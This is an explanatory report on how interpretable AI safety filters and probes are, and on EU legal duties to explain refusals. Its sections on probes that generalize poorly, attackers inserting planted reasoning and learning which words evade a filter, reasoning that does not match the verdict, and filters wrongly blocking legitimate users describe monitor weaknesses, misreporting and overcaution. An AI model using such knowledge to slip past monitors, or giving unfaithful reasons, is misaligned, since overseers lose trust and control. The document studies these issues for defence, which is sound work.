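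### Probes that had learned trigger words

Probes can miss harmful prompts from unfamiliar collections, even though they read activations that depend on context and so might be expected to avoid mistakes over single words. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes for malicious prompts on seven models. Each probe was trained on one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless prompts, and accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same two sets. On two other collections of harmful prompts, no probe caught more than 44%, and one caught none of the prompts in one collection.

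Wang and colleagues then tested what the probes had learned. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of prompts with harmless words while keeping the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They also had it reword these harmless prompts. The table gives results for probes trained with harmful prompts from AdvBench, a public collection.

| Monitored model | Accuracy on familiar prompts | Harmless versions correctly passed | Same content reworded, correctly passed |
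|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged about three quarters of the harmless versions but passed most of them once the wording changed. They had largely learned the phrasing of the harmful prompts. They also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as one about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

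Testing found this fault first and also showed what the probes relied on. The poor results on unfamiliar collections made the researchers suspicious, and they used the rewritten prompts to check particular explanations. These checks worked because the researchers had guessed what the shortcuts might be.

A readable classifier might have helped the researchers guess this. For comparison, they trained a simple classifier on counts of words and short phrases, and its accuracy was mostly above 95% on prompts similar to its training data. When a classifier that uses word counts does nearly as well as one that uses activations, an engineer has reason to suspect that the task is too easy, and can see from the word-count classifier which words make it easy.

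A more expressive probe did not solve the problem. On one model, logistic regression and a small MLP also passed only about 23–30% of the harmless versions. When the researchers asked three of the models whether prompts were safe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on each of four collections. The models could recognize harmful prompts, but the probes had not learned to use that ability because their training data was too narrow. Each class came from only one source, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the label.

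### Leaving out whole datasets

More varied training data reduces this problem but does not remove it. Fomin held each source out of training in turn, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. On all four models, scores were well below those from the usual test, in which every source also supplies training prompts.

| Monitored model | AUC, usual test | AUC, dataset left out | Gap in points |
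|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The usual test gives almost the same score for all four models, so it doesn't show how large the problem is or how much the models differ. For example, Fomin trained the probes without one set of attacks, which were hidden in data that AI agents process. The probe on Llama then caught 98.9% of these attacks, while the probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none.

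Fomin then read classifiers built on SAE features to find out why. To decide which features were shortcuts, Fomin retrained the classifier without each dataset and measured how much of each coefficient survived:

r = smallest value of (coefficient without a dataset / coefficient with all datasets)

If a feature's coefficient is 2.0 with all the data and falls to 0.06 when one dataset is left out, r is 0.03, and the feature was useful almost entirely because of that dataset. Fomin counted features with r below 0.5 as shortcuts. By this measure, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 of 50 were on Gemma. The Llama figure ranges from 14% to 56% of the features, depending on the cut-off.

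Removing all 14 shortcuts from the Llama classifier changed its AUC by only 0.1 point because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Another classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, so clues to the source were spread through many features. An engineer who deleted a few suspicious coefficients might wrongly believe that the filter was fixed.

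Reading also depended on testing in this case, because r compares coefficients from classifiers trained on different data and can't be calculated from a single list. Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama were much more active on malicious prompts than on benign ones, so they would have looked like sensible features to someone reading the original list. When Fomin adjusted the explanations of 1,000 verdicts to give less weight to shortcuts, the 20 most important features changed in 98.1% of them. Nobody has yet checked whether people find the adjusted explanations more useful.

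Seven attempts to make the probes generalize better failed to close the gap. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, later found a partial improvement by testing on left-out datasets. They added a short instruction to classify the user's text after it, then read the activations at the end of the instruction. This raised average AUC by up to about four points. On two of the three models, asking for a choice between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well overall as naming malicious and benign prompts. Someone reading the instruction would probably have expected the meaning of the labels to matter more.

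In these examples, reading was most useful for suggesting faults nobody had suspected, and testing was better for measuring how much those faults mattered. The examples don't show how often reading works, because researchers tend to publish the faults they find, and nobody has counted how many engineers read a list of coefficients and found nothing or missed a fault.

### What people notice in a transparent model

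A list of coefficients can also distract people. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The model used either eight features or just two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predictions, so the experiments isolated the effect of presentation.

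In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients guessed its predictions best. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without coefficients, even though the model was usually more accurate than they were.

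The last two apartments tested whether people would catch the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who had seen the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who had not. The researchers ran variations of the experiment to find out why.

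| Experiment | People | Set-up | Effect of showing coefficients on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimated each price before seeing the model | No significant effect |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants got a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no significant effect with it |

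The researchers think the numbers overloaded people, who then overlooked the strange layout. The third and fourth experiments support this, because the harm disappeared when participants studied the apartment first or when a message pointed out what was odd about it. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices. The coefficient for the total number of rooms was negative, to correct for the bedroom and bathroom counts, and the researchers suggest that this may have confused people.

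A person reviewing blocked requests could make a similar mistake. Given "remove undetectable ransomware today", a reviewer might check that the contributions of "undetectable" and "ransomware" add up correctly and fail to notice that the sender is probably a victim. But the participants were members of the public judging apartments, and trained reviewers might do better.

Coefficients may still be useful for finding faults, since the researchers designed the experiments' traps by reading them. They could see that the model would greatly overvalue extra bathrooms, and they say this analysis would have been harder with a black box. An engineer has time to work out which inputs would make a coefficient misleading, while a reviewer has to decide the case on the screen. A company with a readable filter might therefore do best to give the coefficients to the people who write its tests and warn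 its reviewers when a request is unusual.

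## Expressive classifiers that can still be inspected

Developers can still inspect an expressive filter, even though it has no short list of coefficients. They can choose a formula that breaks down into parts, run a separate program that explains individual decisions, or use a language model that applies a written policy and outputs an explanation.

### A polynomial built on a linear probe

Oldfield and colleagues designed their polynomial classifier to be more accurate than a linear probe while remaining open to inspection. Its input is a list z of a language model's activations, averaged over the prompt:

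score = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ + Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σᵢⱼₖ wᵢⱼₖzᵢzⱼzₖ + …

The bias and the first sum form an ordinary linear probe. The later sums add a coefficient for every group of two to five activations.

The enable/disable problem requires only interactions between pairs of features. This time, let x₁ be +1 for "disable" and −1 for "enable", and let x₂ be +1 for "malware" and −1 for "alarm". The score −x₁x₂ is then +1 for both harmful requests and −1 for both harmless ones.

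With 5,000 activations, a full table of pair coefficients would have 25 million entries, and the table for groups of five would have more than a billion billion. The researchers avoid storing these tables by writing the terms of each degree k as

Σᵣ λᵣ(z·uᵣ)ᵏ, with r running from 1 to 64

Each uᵣ is a direction, with one number per activation. The classifier computes how strongly the prompt's activations point in that direction, raises the result to the power k, and multiplies it by λᵣ. Each degree above the first then needs about 320,000 numbers, and the whole classifier needs about 1.3 million. The price is that 64 directions cannot reproduce every possible table. The enable/disable problem needs just two, (1, −1) and (1, 1):

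−x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ − x₂)² − ¼(x₁ + x₂)²

The researchers train the classifier one degree at a time. They fit the linear probe, freeze its coefficients, train the pair terms to reduce the remaining error, freeze those, and continue with the next degree. If the four enable/disable requests are equally common, the best linear coefficients are all zero, so the linear stage gives every request a probability of 0.5 and only the pair terms tell the requests apart. A developer can stop the sum after any degree, so the method produces five classifiers. When the researchers trained all the degrees together, the shortened versions did not work reliably.

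The stopping point can also depend on the request. After each degree, the program converts the score so far into a probability and stops if it is below τ or above 1 − τ, where τ is set by the developer. In the researchers' made-up example, a question about making a bomb scores −0.12 (a probability of 47%) after the linear term, 0.62 (65%) after the pairs and 1.39 (80%) after the higher terms. With τ at 0.25, the program would flag the question only after the higher terms, when the probability passes 75%.

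The linear coefficients fully explain the verdict only for requests that exit after the linear term, because the higher terms also affect the verdict for every request that continues.

### What one pair of activations contributes

The contribution of a pair follows from the formula. Expanding the square for one direction u gives

(z·u)² = (u₁z₁ + u₂z₂ + …)² = Σᵢⱼ uᵢuⱼzᵢzⱼ

so the coefficient of zᵢzⱼ, added up over all the directions, is Σᵣ λᵣuᵢᵣuⱼᵣ. Two different activations appear together twice in the sum, once in each order. Their total contribution to the score is

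cᵢⱼ = 2zᵢzⱼ Σᵣ λᵣuᵢᵣuⱼᵣ

For "disable malware", both features are 1, and the contribution is 2 × (−¼ − ¼) = −1. This is the entire score, so the combination of the two words fully explains why the request was classified as harmless.

Real activations are much harder to interpret. Oldfield and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a request for instructions for making a nuclear bomb and ran the classifier, with terms up to pairs, on the model's activations. The score was 18.11, a probability of almost exactly 1. The largest pair contributions they showed were about 0.005 each, from activation 4830 paired with 2483 and with 4916. Pairing activation 4830 with 1960 subtracted 0.002.

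A contribution of 0.005 is less than a three-thousandth of the total score of 18.11. Some of that score comes from the linear term, but a model with 5,000 activations has about 12 million pairs, so no short list of pairs would explain much. The activations also have no names, as in a linear probe.

The researchers acknowledge this. They call the explanations mechanistically faithful because each contribution is exactly what the pair added to the score, but they say the combinations are dense and "lack obvious legibility to humans". They suggest building polynomials on SAE features or forcing the classifier to use only a few interactions. The pneumonia GA2M had both named features and few interactions.

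An inspectable formula can also perform poorly on unfamiliar data. In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained the polynomial classifier to predict, from the activations at the first token of an answer, whether the whole answer would be harmful. When they trained it on one dataset and tested it on four others, its average F1 was between 14 and 41, depending on the dataset and the monitored model. Their own method, which ends in an MLP, scored between 42 and 72. Oldfield and colleagues built the polynomial classifier to judge prompts, so this test was outside its intended use.

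### Explaining one decision after the fact

Attribution methods give a post-hoc explanation of a single decision by assigning each input feature a share of the credit. Many of them work on any classifier, including a language model used as a judge.

LIME explains a classifier's output on a text with the coefficients of a small linear model. To fit that model, it makes many copies of the text with some words removed or replaced, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits the model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original.

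SHAP uses an idea from game theory for dividing a payment fairly among team members. It starts from a reference text and adds the features of the real text one at a time, in every possible order. A feature's attribution is the average change in the score when SHAP adds it. A text with 100 words has about 10³⁰ subsets of words, so programs usually estimate the average from a sample.

Integrated gradients requires features that can vary smoothly, such as activations. It moves in a straight line from a reference input to the real one and measures how sensitive the score is to each feature at each step. It then averages each feature's sensitivities and multiplies that average by the feature's total change.

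The earlier formula for the enable/disable problem, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − 0.5, counts "disable" and "malware" as 1 and the alternatives as 0. Suppose someone uses SHAP to explain why "disable malware" scored −0.5, with "enable alarm" as the reference. Changing "enable" to "disable" before changing "alarm" to "malware" raises the score from −0.5 to +0.5. Changing it afterward lowers the score from +0.5 to −0.5. SHAP averages these changes of +1 and −1, so it attributes 0 to "disable", and the same calculation gives 0 for "malware".

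Integrated gradients averages the sensitivity to each feature along the line where both features equal t, as t goes from 0 to 1. That sensitivity is 1 − 2t, so its average is also 0. A simpler method, leave-one-out, replaces one word at a time and records the change in the classifier's output. The LIME figures below assume that each replaced word halves a copy's weight.

| Method | "disable" | "malware" |
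|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −1 | −1 |
| LIME | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| SHAP | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 0 |

All four calculations are correct. SHAP's attributions must add up to the difference between the text's score and the reference's score, and here that difference is zero. But a reader who saw two zeros might conclude that neither word mattered, although replacing either one would make the request harmful. The attributions also depend on the reference. If it were "enable malware", SHAP would give −1 to "disable" and 0 to "malware".

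On a linear classifier, all four methods would attribute to each feature its coefficient times the change in its value. They disagree here because of the interaction, which also makes the classifier expressive. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that all of them rest on assumptions and that anyone who publishes attributions should state those assumptions.

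### How attributions perform in tests

The disagreement is large in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (A correlation of 1 means the two methods rank the features identically, and 0 means their rankings are unrelated.) They also cite a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties all at once, and studies in which adversaries changed attributions almost arbitrarily while barely changing the prediction. An outside auditor who receives only a company's attributions therefore has limited assurance.

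Deletion tests are more encouraging. If an attribution correctly identifies the words that mattered, removing them should lower the classifier's confidence. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) applies this test to a small decision-making model, using 100 examples. LIME and a sampling version of SHAP did better than leave-one-out and random word selection. On a task that involved recognizing medical emergencies, deleting the words LIME ranked highest lowered the probability of the model's original verdict by 0.46 on average.

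This is good evidence that the methods find influential words, though LIME has an advantage in this test because it also works by removing words and measuring how the score changes. Deleting words can also make the text ungrammatical, which may itself affect the score.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used a stricter comparison. They trained a linear probe and an MLP probe to recognize positive film reviews from SAE features of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They then changed the features one at a time inside the language model and measured how much each change shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

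When applied to the MLP probe, SHAP, integrated gradients and a related method agreed fairly well with each other, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. However, their correlations with the measured size of the features' effects were at most 0.28, and they did not reliably predict whether a feature would push the model towards "wonderful" or "awful". The linear probe's coefficients predicted this direction better than any attribution method, with a correlation of 0.41. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right about the language model.

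The test is stricter than necessary for explaining a filter's decisions. For the linear probe, SHAP divides the score exactly among the input features, and someone who wants to know why the probe blocked a request may not care how those features affect the language model's next word. The result matters more to a developer who treats a filter's attributions as evidence about the model it monitors.

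Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so they knew what had changed. When they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, the attribution methods picked out the affected features with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted the one emotional word in a sentence, the AUC was 0.52, about the same as guessing. If this holds for filters, attributions would be better at showing that "ransomware" triggered a block than at showing that the block happened because the user left out "on my own computer".

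### Filters that apply a written policy

Even a perfect attribution shows only what influenced a decision, and people may also want to know what the filter is supposed to do. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two downloadable language models for which a written policy specifies this. The developer supplies the policy along with the text to classify, and the model produces its reasoning and a verdict.

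People train an ordinary classifier by labelling thousands of examples according to a policy and fitting a formula to the labels, so changing the policy means relabelling and retraining. With gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads the policy directly, a developer who finds that the filter blocks ransomware victims can add the sentence "Allow requests for help removing malware" to the policy and run the model again. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) announced a set of ready-made policies for the model. Parents and teachers could read and criticize these policies much more easily than 188,416 coefficients.

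This flexibility has drawbacks. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of its launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computation. The model also makes many mistakes when applying several policies at once. On OpenAI's internal test, which counts a text as correct only if the model gets every policy right, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% and GPT-5 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

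So a model may not follow even a clear policy, and the wording can matter. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* gives advice on how to write policies and how long to make them. Other developers have built similar filters, such as DynaGuard, which checks a transcript against a numbered list of rules and can comment on each rule before it answers "pass" or "fail". *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for filters that receive their policy in the prompt, includes DynaGuard.

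### Whether the stated reason caused the verdict

OpenAI says that developers can review the model's reasoning to understand how it reaches decisions. This works only if the reasoning led to the verdict. A model might label content "unsafe" because of an alarming word and then write a sensible paragraph about the policy. OpenAI trained the internal version of the model by rewarding it for matching experts' judgments, which does not by itself penalize a misleading explanation.

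In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested 12 open reasoning models released in 2025 on 7,186 problems in areas such as mathematics, law and scientific peer review. They ran each model twice on a problem, the second time with a plausible but mistaken passage inserted at the start of its reasoning. They counted the model as faithful on that problem if it met two conditions. Its reasoning and answer had to be consistent in both runs, with any change of position explained, and the inserted passage had to change either the answer or the conclusion of the reasoning.

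By this standard, 49.7% of the cases were unfaithful. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI used to make gpt-oss-safeguard, were among the least faithful. The smaller one was faithful in 32.1% of cases and the larger one in 27.5%, compared with 73.3% for the best model, Qwen3-32B. The gpt-oss models did better on legal questions (59% and 40%), which are perhaps the closest to applying a policy.

Training may be part of the cause. Adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered faithfulness from 60% to 46% in one family of models and from 61% to 51% in another. Han and colleagues suggest that such training rewards correct answers whether or not the reasoning supports them. They also found no reliable link between accuracy and faithfulness, so a filter's low error rate does not show that the reasons it gives are faithful.

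These figures probably overstate the problem for filters. A model that ignores a mistake planted in its reasoning and keeps its correct answer can count as unfaithful, but a filter should resist planted reasoning because attackers may try to insert it. The study also did not include any filtering tasks.

A test on medical decisions comes closer to the situation of a blocked user. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) examines language models that decide whether patients qualify for clinical trials. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, then ran the model again. GPT-5 changed its decision in 59.5% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 65.0%. In the other cases, a patient who had fixed every stated problem would still have been rejected. The models may have had other, unstated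 grounds, and the language model that checked the edited records may have made mistakes, but the stated reasons were clearly an incomplete guide to what would change the decision.

In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found safety filters that identified a harm in their reasoning but still answered "safe", and filters that described a request as acceptable and then blocked it. Their training method reduced both kinds of contradiction. Readers can notice a contradiction, but they can't tell from reading a consistent explanation whether it affected the verdict.

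Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, built a filter called ARBITER that writes one argument that the request is harmless and another that it is harmful, compares them and gives a verdict. If the verdict is "unsafe", it also lists the phrases responsible. Two people checked 200 of its answers and found that the comparison agreed with the final verdict in about 85% of them. In some of the rest, the comparison may have favored neither reading rather than contradicting the verdict.

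The phrases did better. When the researchers deleted every listed phrase from requests that ARBITER had correctly flagged, the average probability of "unsafe" fell from 0.99 to between 0.19 and 0.56, depending on the training and test data. At 0.56, the filter would still be slightly more likely to block a request than allow it. Deleting an equal number of random phrases would show how much of the drop depended on which phrases were deleted.

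ARBITER's reasoning made it about ten times slower than a filter that gives only a verdict. On WildGuardMix, a version trained without reasoning had an F1 of 87.95, compared with 88.87 for the full system. If a model can judge requests almost as well without writing reasons, the reasons may contribute little to the verdict. Developers may also be tempted to remove them. *RealGuard* (2026) describes a filter that reasons in activations instead of words for routine decisions, which makes it 12.6 to 15.7 times as fast as an earlier filter that writes out its reasoning.

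Researchers disagree about whether better models will fix the problem. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks models to edit a text so that their own decision about it would change. Larger models succeeded more often, but in the *RFEval* tests the larger gpt-oss model was less faithful than the smaller one. In the self-explanation study, asking for a rationale first made the edits look more like human explanations while making them less faithful, so people may be poor judges of which explanations to trust.

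Developers can train for faithfulness directly. *VeriSpoof* (2026) describes training a fake-audio detector on explanations with the key finding reversed, such as "no synthetic segment" in place of a marked segment, so that its decision follows the stated finding. Developers could train a text filter similarly, and testers could then edit its reasons and check whether the verdict changes.

### One mistake, inspected in three ways

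Suppose a filter blocks a ransomware victim's message, "remove undetectable ransomware today". The kind of filter determines what an engineer can learn about the mistake.

With a polynomial classifier, the engineer has the exact rule. If its features were words, the engineer could see that the coefficient for the pair "remove" and "ransomware" was not negative enough, correct it, and work out the effect on every other request containing both words. When the features are activations, the engineer still has the exact rule but would not know which numbers to change.

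An attribution method shows what influenced this decision. It might attribute the decision mostly to "ransomware", and the engineer could check this by replacing the word and running the filter again. But an attribution can hide an interaction, as with the two zeros for "disable malware", and it doesn't guarantee how the filter will treat the next request.

The engineer can read the written policy to see what the filter was meant to do. If the policy allows requests for help removing malware, the model misapplied it by flagging one. If the policy doesn't mention victims, the model may have followed it correctly, and the policy needs rewriting. Coefficients and attributions cannot distinguish these two cases. The policy doesn't show why the model misapplied it, though, and the model's own explanation may be wrong.

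One filter can combine some of these advantages. The clinical-trial system derives its decision from explicit conditions, so by design its stated grounds determine the outcome. In a similar safety filter, a language model would answer a dozen yes-or-no questions drawn from the policy, such as whether the request names a malicious program and whether the user wants to remove it. A polynomial with a term for each answer and each pair of answers would then combine them. The polynomial would have 12 coefficients for the questions, 66 for the pairs and a bias, which a person could read in a few minutes.

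The language model's answers would still come from a network that nobody can read, but people could check each answer against the text. The filter would miss any harm that the questions did not cover, and it would have to run a language model on every request. Experiments would be needed to find out whether it could match the accuracy of a filter without these restrictions.

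## Who is owed a reason when a filter acts

When a filter blocks "remove undetectable ransomware today", an engineer can open the filter, rerun it and check its policy, but the person who sent the message sees only a refusal. A filter on training data doesn't refuse anyone's request, but when a filter acts on a request or an answer, the user, the developer who has to repair the filter, a reviewer who receives the flag, and a regulator or outside auditor may all want a reason. A list of coefficients is much more useful to some of them than to others.

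### Developers and reviewers

A developer needs a reason that also holds for other requests, so that fixing one mistake doesn't cause new ones. A word-based linear filter can supply such a reason. In the invented ransomware example, the victim's message scored 0.2, just above the threshold of 0. If the developer lowers the coefficient for "undetectable" from 1.7 to 1.4, the message's score falls to −0.1 and it gets through, while "write undetectable ransomware today" is still blocked with a score of 1.5. The change lowers the score of every request containing the word by exactly 0.3.

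Developers can also make repairs without reading coefficients, as Anthropic did when it rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it.

A reviewer decides what to do about one person, and needs to see the passage that triggered the flag, the rule it may break and the conversation around it. Coefficients can distract from these, as happened to the people who overlooked a strange apartment because they were looking at the model's numbers. Some reviewers also look for patterns across many messages, and knowing how much each word contributed in a single message would not help them much with that. OpenAI's 2024 account of its moderation, for example, describes human investigators who search for activity that could be used to defraud people and then act on the accounts involved.

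Nothing can replace the original text when someone reviews a decision to remove it. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes over social media decisions, ruled for some users simply because the platform never sent it the content, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe's First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*.

### People whose requests are refused

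Security researchers can expect some wrongful refusals, since Anthropic and OpenAI both accept that their cybersecurity safeguards will affect some legitimate work. In its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI promises users a complaints procedure for "certain moderation decisions", but the letter does not specify whether these include a single refused answer.

The explanation a user needs depends on what went wrong. A ransomware victim whose message the filter misclassified needs to know which rule it applied and that rewording the message may work. If a filter stops a programmer's work that has nothing to do with cybersecurity, the programmer needs to know at least that a filter acted, or they may waste hours looking for a fault in their own code. Someone who gets a worse answer because the filter sent their request to a weaker model also needs to know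 that it acted.

A biologist may have a legitimate need for information that the rule does restrict. Rewording the request won't help, because what matters is who the biologist is and where they work, and the request doesn't contain that information. The classifier's coefficients can't show that these facts matter, because the classifier never had them as features. The biologist needs either an appeal that accepts evidence from outside the text or trusted access, in which a company verifies certain users and relaxes the filter for them.

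### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The EU's highest court has considered whether a formula counts as an explanation. The case began when a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month phone contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company, had given the customer a poor automated rating. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet Austria failed to provide it.

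The administrative court in Vienna then had to decide what the company should disclose. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, the court thought the customer should receive at least the data behind the factors, the mathematical formula and the concrete values involved. For a linear classifier, those would roughly be the features, coefficients and contributions.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, ruled on automated credit assessment in case C-203/22. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person assessed can understand which personal data it used and how. Disclosing the algorithm is not enough. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that this goes further than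 earlier guidelines, which said that companies need not disclose the full algorithm. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* adds that a detailed account of every step is not enough either, because people need an explanation they can use to contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

A company therefore could not satisfy this right by sending a user the coefficients of a linear filter, because a list of 100,000 words and numbers is neither concise nor intelligible to most people. A filter with a dozen named checks might be a better starting point, since the court was concerned with complex formulas. The company would still have to explain in plain language how it had applied those checks.

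### What would have changed the decision

The court suggested that a company could tell people to what extent different data would have led to a different result. Word-based linear filters are well suited to this. A program can delete words from a blocked request, starting with the one that contributes most to the score, until the score no longer exceeds the threshold. No smaller set of deletions would work, because deleting one word doesn't change how much the others contribute. In the victim's message, deleting either "ransomware" or "undetectable" is enough.

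To find the smallest change that would reverse an expressive classifier's verdict, the program has to delete words and run the filter again. A text of 100 different words allows 100 single deletions, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, so the search soon becomes slow. But if the filter lets an edited text through, that edit would certainly have changed the verdict. With a linear filter, the program can find the smallest change quickly. This isn't true of a linear probe on activations, because deleting one word can alter the activations for every word after it, so the program has to run the language model again.

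Even the smallest change that would have let a request through may be a poor explanation of why it was blocked. Telling ransomware victims that their request for help would have gone through if they had not mentioned ransomware is accurate but no use to them.

### Where the comparison with credit scoring ends

A credit rating describes a person, who may not know what data the company holds, whereas a filter usually classifies text that the user wrote and can reread. The user doesn't know the filter's rule, or how the filter applied it.

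The GDPR right also covers only automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. One refused chatbot answer probably doesn't qualify, but losing an account needed for work might. The law may also change. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the European Parliament and the Council were still negotiating proposed amendments to the GDPR when separate changes to the AI Act took effect in summer 2026.

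Explanations can also affect behavior differently in lending and in filtering. If a lender tells applicants that paying off a debt would improve their rating, those who do so usually become safer borrowers. An attacker who learns which word to remove to get past a filter is just as dangerous as before.

### Refusals under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, contains a more direct duty to give reasons. Article 17, which Prighter's *Article 17* reproduces in full, applies to hosting services, which store information at their users' request. A host must send a user a statement of reasons if it imposes certain restrictions because the user's information is illegal or breaks the host's terms. These restrictions include removing or demoting content, stopping payments, suspending all or part of the service, and suspending an account.

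The statement must give the facts behind the decision, the law or contract term involved, the reasons the content breaches it, and the user's options for redress. Where applicable, it must also describe how the company used automation, including whether software detected the content. All of this must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible.

Telling the user that software detected and removed the content would seem to satisfy Article 17's requirement about automation. The article does not require the company to reveal how the software calculated its result. Explaining why the content breaks a particular rule is harder, and neither a score of 1.8 nor the coefficients behind it would do that. A filter that applies a written policy can at least name the rule, though the reason it outputs may not be the actual basis for its decision.

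Some people get no statement of reasons. Article 17 applies only if the host knows the user's electronic contact details, so it may not help someone who uses a chatbot without logging in. It also excludes deceptive high-volume commercial content, which is roughly spam.

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 17 applies to chatbots. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, report an argument by Hacker and colleagues that providers of large generative models are not hosts, because the model produces the text and the user only requests it. Lorente and Gardhouse accept this for the model's answers, but they argue that ChatGPT hosts users' prompts, which it keeps so that people can return to old conversations, and custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up and can publish.

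The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the DSA on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation depends on ChatGPT's search function, and that the Commission may or may not designate the chat function separately. OpenAI's DSA report for 2025 already covers ordinary chats as well as search and custom GPTs, but a company can report on a service without conceding that it is a host.

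If Lorente and Gardhouse are right, the wording of Article 17 still suggests different answers for different actions.

| What the company does | Does it owe a statement of reasons? |
|---|---|
| Removes a published custom GPT for breaking its terms | Very probably |
| Suspends an account because of its prompts | Probably, if storing prompts makes the chat service a host |
| Refuses one request, or gives it to a weaker model | Doubtful, because this would have to count as suspending part of the service |
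| Stops an answer because of what the model wrote | Unlikely, because the user did not provide that text |

A broad reading of "suspending part of the service" has some support, because OpenAI files even warnings to users under suspension of the service in its 2025 data. But that is OpenAI's choice about how to fill in a reporting form, and no court has to follow it.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act also imposes transparency duties, but few of them concern a chatbot's refusals. The European Commission's summary of Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, lists duties such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and marking AI-generated content. None of the listed duties requires giving a reason for blocking a request.

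The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out when a person can ask an organization that used a high-risk AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The system must also fall within one of the areas listed in Annex III to the Act. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives recruitment, creditworthiness, education and law enforcement as examples. Annex III does not list filters on general-purpose chatbots. A filter inside a recruitment system might fall under Article 86 if it discarded job applications it mistook for abuse. Even then, the GDPR's right to an explanation takes precedence where it applies, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme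 on algorithms and society.

Article 13 is more relevant to reviewers. It requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately (*Article 13*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The required standard is "an appropriate type and degree of transparency", which leaves room for expressive classifiers.

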